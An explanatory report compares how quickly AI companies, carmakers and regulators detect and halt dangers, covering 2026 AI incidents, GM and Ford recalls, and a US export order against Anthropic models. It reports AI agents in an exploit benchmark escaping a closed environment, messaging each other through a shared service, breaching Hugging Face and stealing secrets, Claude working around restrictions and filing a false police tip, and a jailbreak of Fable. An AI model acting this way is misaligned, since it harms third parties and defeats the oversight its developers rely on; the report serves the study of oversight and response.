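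Even directors who would eventually vote to stop may delay the vote with $184 million a day at stake. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain after the company missed a revenue target. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but directors and employees may still care about the share price.

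Anthropic has given investors little reason to expect it to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as promising to host outside evaluators but leaving the rest of "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing AI progress, to the industry as a whole. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. The board still has the legal power to halt that research, but a director who wanted to do so would have to argue against the business plan the company had just presented to the public.

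### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six directors made the decision, without Altman or the board's chair, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following the staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

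The formal vote to remove Sam Altman took up only a small part of the time between the first doubts and the OpenAI board's decision. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who removed Altman, testified in 2025 that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

No training, internal use or public access stopped during the episode, so it was not a halt. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

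Employees might react differently to a safety halt. The board could show them test results instead of a vague complaint about candour, and it could leave a popular chief executive in place. Some employees might have asked for the halt themselves. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not provoke a comparable revolt, but management had ordered or accepted them, so they offer little evidence of how employees would react to a halt that the chief executive opposes. If he refused to carry out the halt, the directors would have to dismiss him, which would put them close to their position in November 2023.

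Anthropic's share structure would offer limited protection against a similar reversal. In 2023, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and could not vote out its directors, but it could offer the staff jobs and computing power, which made their threat to leave credible. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat if a rival offered to hire them, whatever votes their shares carried.

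## How fast companies reacted to incidents in 2026

An alarm at OpenAI on July 19, 2026, led the company to discover that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After the alarm, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test that had caused it. But an internal team had seen early signs of the same problem in late May.

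The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal service called Artifactory, which they used to install software.

### Warnings before the breach

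According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent sent the first message to other agents on May 12, during training, when it left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes to communicate and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say in the report whom the team told.

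OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. A model of that description later led the break-in. That model could read notes left by earlier agents, and OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the model. If OpenAI had acted on the May sighting, it might have caught the behaviour sooner and prevented some of it.

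On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the staff "determined" this, while OpenAI calls it advice. If the advice was binding, OpenAI took about 32 days from the May sighting to decide, and the decision was a miss. Otherwise, OpenAI had not yet decided. The alert may have been easy to dismiss because the agents' task was to hack.

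The agents' activity crashed Artifactory late on July 4. The next day responders opened a security incident, found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced it eight days earlier. Those leaders restarted the tests without learning that the agents had been working together.

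### Nine days to find the source

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. On July 11, a Saturday, they obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It ended two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the last recorded action as 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not treat them as urgent enough to connect them in time. It has since improved its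 alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Two days is quick compared with most of the intervals in these cases, but the agents needed only half a day to gain control of whole clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial AI models the company first tried during its investigation refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and within hours finished work that would usually take days.

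Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Willison dates this contact to July 16. Neither company connected the attack to OpenAI's tests until July 20. That day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

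The Hugging Face breach lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI found its connection to the breach on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. These dates are consistent with both published accounts of the delay. Tom's Hardware counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

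Outside investigators have checked only part of this timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research employee, covers what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that activity fell after many of their runs ended on July 12, for reasons it could not establish. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so the times of staff decisions come from OpenAI's account.

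### The alarm of July 19

A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm that led to the discovery. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

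After the incident, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, which could have prevented much of this had it been in place. Staff paged at 12:03 would have had until 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alarm was about unusual activity by internal accounts, and OpenAI might not have classed it as one of the most serious.

The rule might have made more difference on June 27, when responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. Both alerts came on a weekend, as did the one on July 5, so a small on-call team probably judged them first. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

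### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI expanded its response from one test to a family of models over six days. By July 20 it had blocked all runs of ExploitGym and paused some internal use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of other models derived from that model.

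Stopping everything took longer than deciding to stop. On July 29, staff found and shut down another, little-used version from the same model family. OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop tests across the company by type of model or task.

None of these stops affected public access. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, remained available to customers with its normal safeguards.

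That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The company has not given a start date, but it said on August 18 that the pause was over, so the pause must have begun by August 4, at most 16 days after the alarm.

OpenAI resumed work in stages. It restored a restricted way for models to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each type of research work separately. On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Eight days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, the company released GPT-6 Astra to the public. The release came less than seven weeks after the alarm.

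### Anthropic's false police tip

The Hugging Face breach led other developers to look for similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Meta made a similar disclosure. The companies found these incidents after the fact, which suggests that their monitoring had not caught them as they happened.

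On October 9, Anthropic published a wider report on actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The October report came between 70 and 100 days after the tip, depending on the tip's exact date.

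The two months cover both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, so the total does not show which took longer. If Anthropic noticed late, it needed better monitoring of what its models did online. If it noticed early but told the police late, it needed a faster way to approve an awkward disclosure.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble. The suspension did not halt training or public access to its models. A company can take such a broad step without first working out which tests are dangerous, but the tests become less realistic, because a model may behave differently when it cannot reach the real internet.

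### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a gap in its misuse filters, which are meant to block requests for dangerous help, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats ran without the filters for biological weapons.

A missing filter is harder to notice than a misbehaving agent because it produces no alarm. The agents at OpenAI crashed a service and set off security tools, but a chat that bypasses a filter looks like any other chat, so more people reading alerts would not have helped. Anthropic could normally find such a gap within a day by sending a known forbidden request through every route to its models daily and checking that the filter blocks it.

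The decision should also have been easier than OpenAI's, because turning a filter back on uses some computing power and causes some mistaken refusals but doesn't require stopping a model. The eleven months are therefore almost no evidence of how Anthropic would decide on a halt, though they do show a lot about how quickly it notices a problem.

### Slow noticing and slow deciding

| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval | What took the time |
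|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Team sees forbidden internet access, about May 26 | Staff let the test continue, June 27 | About 32 days | Escalation |
| OpenAI | Alert, June 27 | Staff let the test continue | Not published | Deciding |
| OpenAI | Agents regain internet access, July 8 | Alarm, July 19 | 11.5 days | Noticing |
| OpenAI | Alarm, July 19 | First test runs stop, July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Investigating and deciding |
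| OpenAI | Alarm, July 19 | Research model's training stops, July 25 | 6 days | Investigating and deciding |
| OpenAI | Agents obtain Hugging Face data, July 11 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, July 20 | 9 days | Noticing |
| Hugging Face | Detection, about July 11 | Attack ends, July 13 | 2 days | Confirming and containing |
| Hugging Face | Attack ends, July 13 | Public disclosure, July 16 | 3 days | Disclosure |
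| Anthropic | False police tip, July | Anthropic detects and reports it | About 2 months | Noticing and reporting |
| Anthropic | Filter gap opens | Anthropic notices | 11 months | Noticing |

OpenAI stopped the test on July 19, 54 days after someone at the company saw at least part of the problem in May. It lost most of those days because a warning did not reach the right people and on-call staff let a test continue. If the count starts on July 8 instead, noticing the problem took 98% of the time before OpenAI began stopping the test, so by that measure the company decided quickly once it knew.

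Better monitoring would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if the people who answered had stopped the test. But when an alert reached people on June 27, they let the test run.

OpenAI has not published enough to calculate several of its intervals. It has not given the hour of the June 27 alert or of the staff's advice, or named the person who could have overruled the staff. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee, but did not say when the briefings began. Investigators may fill some of these gaps, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents. The table also omits incidents that nobody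 has noticed yet, so it probably understates how long noticing takes.

The only halt to training with a known date is OpenAI's on July 25, six days after the alarm and 28 days after staff let the test continue. It is a weak guide to how long a company would take to stop training its next flagship model, because OpenAI had no plans to sell the prototype, only a few employees used it, and it had already attacked another company. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is a closer comparison because it affected models intended for release, but its start date is unknown, so the delay before it can only be put at 16 days or less.

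## Delay in vehicle safety recalls

In *The Recall Decision Exposed* (2022), Astvansh, Ball and Josefy studied 2,120 vehicle recalls in the United States from 2009 to 2018 and found that carmakers took an average of 282 days to issue a recall after first becoming aware of a defect. This record is far larger than the handful of AI incidents in 2026. Carmakers, like AI companies, hold most of the evidence about their own products.

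A recall obliges the manufacturer to repair or replace a vehicle or refund its owner. Owners can usually keep driving during a recall, whereas airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX while it was grounded. A recall is therefore a milder step than halting public access to an AI model. The delay in these cases is measured up to when the company decides on a recall or when it notifies the regulator, which it normally does within a week of deciding.

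### How a carmaker decides

Warning signs reach a carmaker through warranty claims, customer complaints, dealers, suppliers and its own tests. Engineers investigate, and a committee then decides whether the car has a defect that affects safety.

Carmakers can decide on a recall quickly. On April 28, 2015, a supplier told General Motors (GM) about a fault in a machine that assembled steering parts. GM opened an investigation three days later, used the supplier's production records to trace the affected cars, and decided on a recall on June 26, 59 days after the warning. BMW took 16 days in 2009 after a brake disc failed while a car was being driven at one of its plants.

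The company then has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM, this period starts when the company determines that the defect is related to safety. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971) is NHTSA's letter answering a truck maker that wanted 15 days instead. Five working days are normally seven calendar days, about 2.5% of the average time to a recall, and the rest of that time has no fixed limit.

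NHTSA can also open its own investigations. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for information. It may then conduct an engineering analysis, which includes testing the vehicles, and can order a recall afterward. But it investigates only a small share of possible defects. In 2019 it received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but opened only 88 investigations, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Manufacturers often started a recall before the agency opened a case.

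### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash.

In February 2002, a supplier's engineer warned GM that a torque of only 9.5 newton-centimetres could turn the ignition switch, below GM's minimum of 15, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Ray DeGiorgio, GM's engineer in charge of the part, called it "the switch from hell" but let it go into production.

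After the recall, GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The table combines his findings with those of federal prosecutors and other accounts.

| Date | Event | Time until GM decided on a recall |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | Supplier warns that the switch turns too easily | 12 years |
| November 2004 | GM has an internal problem report on the switch | 9 years |
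| February 2005 | GM warns dealers, but not customers, of possible stalling | 9 years |
| June 2005 | GM says publicly that the switch is not a safety problem | 8.5 years |
| 2006 | DeGiorgio approves a stronger switch under the old part number | 7 to 8 years |
| 2007 | GM staff begin to notice airbags failing to inflate | 6 to 7 years |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warn that the delay could lead to punitive damages | 2 to 3 years |
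| Spring 2012 | GM staff know that the switch can disable the airbags | About 20 months |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff finds that GM had changed the switch | About 10 months |
| December 2013 | A GM committee considers a recall | About 6 weeks |
| January 31, 2014 | GM decides on a recall | 0 |

When the supplier warned that a part missed its specification, nobody had yet shown that this was dangerous. It is fairer to measure deliberation delay from the 2004 reports of stalling, which makes it about nine years.

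#### An inconvenience, not a danger

GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas's finding that they treated it as a matter of "customer convenience", a category that got much less attention than safety. GM had designed the airbags not to inflate when a car was switched off, to protect people in parked cars. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that if the ignition switch slipped while the car was moving, it would disable the airbags too.

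The classification also changed what the committees discussed. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that because the committees saw no danger, they debated whether each possible fix was worth its cost. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a March 2005 presentation to one committee that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Its notice to dealers suggested that customers remove unessential items from their key chains.

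GM decided in 2005 not to recall the cars, which was a miss, and took almost nine years to reverse that decision.

#### Committees and a missing part number

Valukas had trouble finding out who made the decisions. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his remark that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees". When the committee with authority over recalls considered the case in December 2013, nobody told it about the deaths. It therefore felt no urgency, according to a passage of the report in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, and GM took about six more weeks to decide.

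The unchanged part number hid the cause of the airbag failures. Investigators saw that accident data differed sharply before and after the 2008 model year, but GM's records suggested that all the cars had the same switch. DeGiorgio told them he had never changed it. Fortune (2014) reports that he later said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change. GM's staff did not understand what had happened until 2013, when an expert for a lawyer suing the company took the switches apart and compared them.

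#### Confusion or concealment

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed that GM's engineers had simply misunderstood the danger. In a letter to Valukas, it called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges. It argued that GM had treated stalling alone as a safety defect in a 2004 recall, and that the company's own reports of deaths and injuries had revealed the problem that year. GM paid for the Valukas investigation, so the criticism deserves some weight, although his report was unflattering and GM dismissed 15 employees after it.

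Federal prosecutors found that GM knowingly concealed the defect in the last 20 months of the delay. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, staff who knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags kept their investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could fully explain and handle the problem. Meanwhile, dealers kept selling used cars with the faulty switch, and GM certified that the cars' ignition systems met all safety standards. Better analysis might have shortened the earlier part of the delay, but by 2012 GM's staff understood the problem well enough to act.

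#### Deaths, vehicles and penalties

By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, but Bloomberg (2015) reported that the ignition switch had been linked to at least 124. The first recall notice covered 619,122 US vehicles, and GM expanded the recall twice in the next seven weeks, to 2,190,934. GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million, or about $16 per vehicle, which was then the legal maximum for a related series of violations. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit another $900 million to settle the criminal case.

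GM notified NHTSA on February 7, 2014. A GM press release reproduced by The Gentleman Racer dates the recall decision to January 31, five working days earlier, so by that date GM was on time. GM still admitted in the consent order that it had broken the five-day rule. The authorities were able to challenge the company's date, but only after people had died and investigators had obtained GM's internal records.

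NHTSA had missed the problem too. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) describes an earlier inspector general's audit, which found that the agency had information linking the switch to fatal accidents as early as 2007.

### Ford's rear-view cameras

Ford was late to recall vehicles with faulty rear-view cameras. NHTSA contacted the company in July 2020 about complaints it was receiving. Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* reports that at a meeting a month later, Ford revealed data showing high failure rates in several 2020 models. The company recalled more than 620,000 vehicles in September. The delay did not depend on a hidden part change or a misunderstanding about airbags.

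The recall came about two months after the regulator's first contact. Ford must have begun accumulating failure data before the meeting, so the full delay was longer, but the published dates do not show by how much.

About a year after the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether Ford had acted soon enough. In November 2024, it announced a $165 million penalty for the late recall and for providing inaccurate and incomplete information, though Ford disputed the findings. NHTSA took roughly three years to conclude that Ford had been too slow, far longer than Ford took to recall the cars after NHTSA contacted it.

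According to Fortune (2024), Ford's penalty consists of a $65 million payment, $45 million that Ford must spend on complying with the law, and $55 million that is deferred. The whole penalty comes to about $266 per recalled vehicle, compared with $16 in GM's civil case. NHTSA also announced combined penalties of $210 million against Hyundai and Kia for late recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles, or about $131 per vehicle. These larger sums make delay less attractive, but a company still has to weigh the certain cost of a recall today against a penalty that may come years later.

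Only the airbag maker Takata has received a larger penalty from NHTSA than Ford. Takata's defective inflators had killed 24 people and injured more than 400 in the United States by January 2023.

### How long recalls usually take

Times varied widely around the 282-day average. Jaguar averaged 124 days and Suzuki 733. GM averaged 160 days over 198 recalls, which was faster than most of its rivals, but its individual times ranged from 5 to 2,581 days.

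These figures count from the first date in the history that each manufacturer must send to NHTSA with its recall report. Astvansh and colleagues checked those dates against complaints to the regulator and found earlier complaints about the same defect for only 21 recalls, or 1%. Earlier public complaints therefore seem rare, but this check cannot detect evidence that stayed inside the company. GM's longest time in the data is about seven years. If the ignition-switch recall is in the sample, its measured time must start well after GM's internal problem report of November 2004, which came more than nine years before the recall.

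Larger recalls took longer, averaging 125 days for fewer than 100 vehicles and 571 days for more than 500,000. Manufacturers may hesitate when a recall is expensive. Delay could also make recalls larger, because a carmaker keeps building cars with the defect while it decides. Complicated defects may also take longer to diagnose.

In nine of the ten years, recalls that NHTSA had influenced took longer on average than those manufacturers began on their own. NHTSA tends to step in when a company has not acted, so this difference does not mean the regulator slowed the recalls down.

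#### The regulator's own delays

NHTSA also takes a long time to start an investigation. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) covers 628 investigations that the agency opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. The median time from the first complaint to the opening of an investigation was 567 days. The mean was 937 days because a few cases took much longer, the longest almost 16 years. NHTSA then took a median of 212 days to close an investigation.

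Measuring delay from the first complaint is a harsh standard. One report of a stalled engine is weak evidence among tens of thousands of complaints a year, and its importance may be clear only in hindsight. Opening a case on every complaint would also produce many false alarms. Even among the investigations that NHTSA chose to open and later closed, 46% did not lead to a recall.

The agency's own targets allow for this, because they start when it opens an investigation. Even so, the 2023 audit found that 26 of a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 ran past their targets, as did seven of eight from 2021.

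| Type of investigation | Target | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Check on an earlier recall | 120 days | 488 | None in sample |
| Audit of a manufacturer | 120 days (auditors' yardstick) | 1,053 | None in sample |

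The later figures look better partly because the auditors had less time to observe those cases. Half of the 2021 investigations were still open, as were 11 of the 27 older ones, so the final averages will be higher. The samples are also small. Damavandi and Astvansh, who counted only closed investigations over a longer period, found that preliminary evaluations took 203 days on average, much less than the auditors' figures but still well over the target.

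Federal law gives the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) 120 days to answer a petition, but one petitioner waited 695 days for a refusal. NHTSA staff blamed delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approval, extensions for manufacturers and the time needed to word refusals tactfully. The agency's defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year as before.

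### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies can lose track of their own evidence the way GM did. If engineers changed a model's safeguards but kept its version name, someone studying its failures would be as puzzled as GM's investigators were, because the failure rate would change while the records showed a single product. Keeping exact records of each version would prevent this with little effort.

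AI companies also face commercial pressure similar to that on carmakers. An AI company loses the most when it halts public access to its most popular model, just as a carmaker spends the most on its largest recalls.

Cars differ from AI models in how their dangers come to light. If a defect causes one crash a year for every 100,000 cars, a fleet of two million will have about 20 crashes a year. That is enough to show a pattern, although GM did not act quickly even when a pattern was visible. A model in training has not been used on that scale, and its first serious failure could be the catastrophe that the company hoped to prevent. A publicly available model is more like a car, because millions of people may use it and report smaller harms.

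AI companies also have less time. A 282-day delay could outlast the model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over its servers within hours. But an AI company can carry out a halt much faster than a carmaker can repair a fleet. NHTSA reports that nearly 80% of recalls have a final remedy available within 60 days, but those recalls cover only about half of recalled vehicles because large recalls take longer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once.

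NHTSA has had more than half a century to develop its powers to demand data, test products and order recalls, and it still misses its targets. State laws on frontier AI are much newer. An AI regulator with similar powers would probably be slow at first too, especially if it depended on companies for evidence.

Some deadlines in AI companies' safety frameworks start when the company makes its own determination, as the recall deadline does. NHTSA's settlement with GM includes two measures to limit the time before that determination. GM may not postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that it has yet to find the exact cause of a defect, a remedy or a plan for the repairs, and this requirement has no end date. For a year, GM also had to send the regulator a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration for cars already on the road. An AI company could give a regulator or outside evaluator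 a similar list of unresolved warnings about its models. The list would give outsiders a date from which to measure the delay, though it would not force the company to decide.

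## Government orders and their legal deadlines

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, about a day after Amazon reportedly warned officials about one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The department had no AI safety law it could use, so it used export controls, which let it act without a hearing or any published evidence.

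Laws written for frontier AI mostly limit how long companies can take to report an incident, with deadlines ranging from one day to about two weeks. They do not set a deadline for officials to decide what to do about it.

### From the warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters to keep it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

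Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week. They found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

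Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also dates Amazon's warning to Thursday, and says at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. But the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report, puts Jassy's conversation on Friday. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

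The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Financial Times and Fortune also reported the 90-minute deadline, but all three outlets got that figure from people close to Anthropic.

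Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the department's letter. In Axios' timeline, the 90 minutes ran out almost three hours before the letter arrived.

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| June 11 | Amazon reportedly warns officials | About 1 day before |
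| June 12, 1 pm | Government reportedly gives Anthropic 90 minutes | 4 hours 21 minutes before |
| June 12, 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | 2 hours 51 minutes before |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Letter arrives | 0 |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Both models are offline | About 4 hours 40 minutes after |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington end without agreement | 4 days after |
| June 26 | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days after |
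| June 30 | Government withdraws the order | 18 days after |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 days after |

Amazon tested Fable after its release, so the deliberation delay was less than four days from the first evidence of the bypass to the order. It was about one day from the warning to officials. By comparison, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash.

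But officials may have done some of their deliberating before the warning. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. According to the same report, Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. If this is right, Amazon gave officials a reason to do something they were already considering, and the one-day delay is a poor guide to how fast a government could respond to a danger it had not thought about.

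The order halted public access to two models and their internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees, but not training. Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models, including to develop the next ones, and customers could still use all of the company's older models.

### The "is-informed" letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter was an order that export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the delay of proposing a rule and inviting public comments. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

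The department also did not need other agencies to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. According to the Miami Herald, he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, although Lutnick had not literally ordered a shutdown.

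#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had a weak legal case for controlling access to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, including allies.

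It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that providing remote access to cloud software was not an export if they transferred no underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked the power to control it.

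A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an unconvincing reason to treat access as handing over the technology, because the bureau's rules do not treat ordinary software that way. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

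Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought it best fit a model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy of the model and which ordinary users never receive. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

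A customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on June 23, after both models had been offline for 11 days. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, planned to seek an injunction. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

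### The reasons for the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that this could make a cyberweapon usable. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly.

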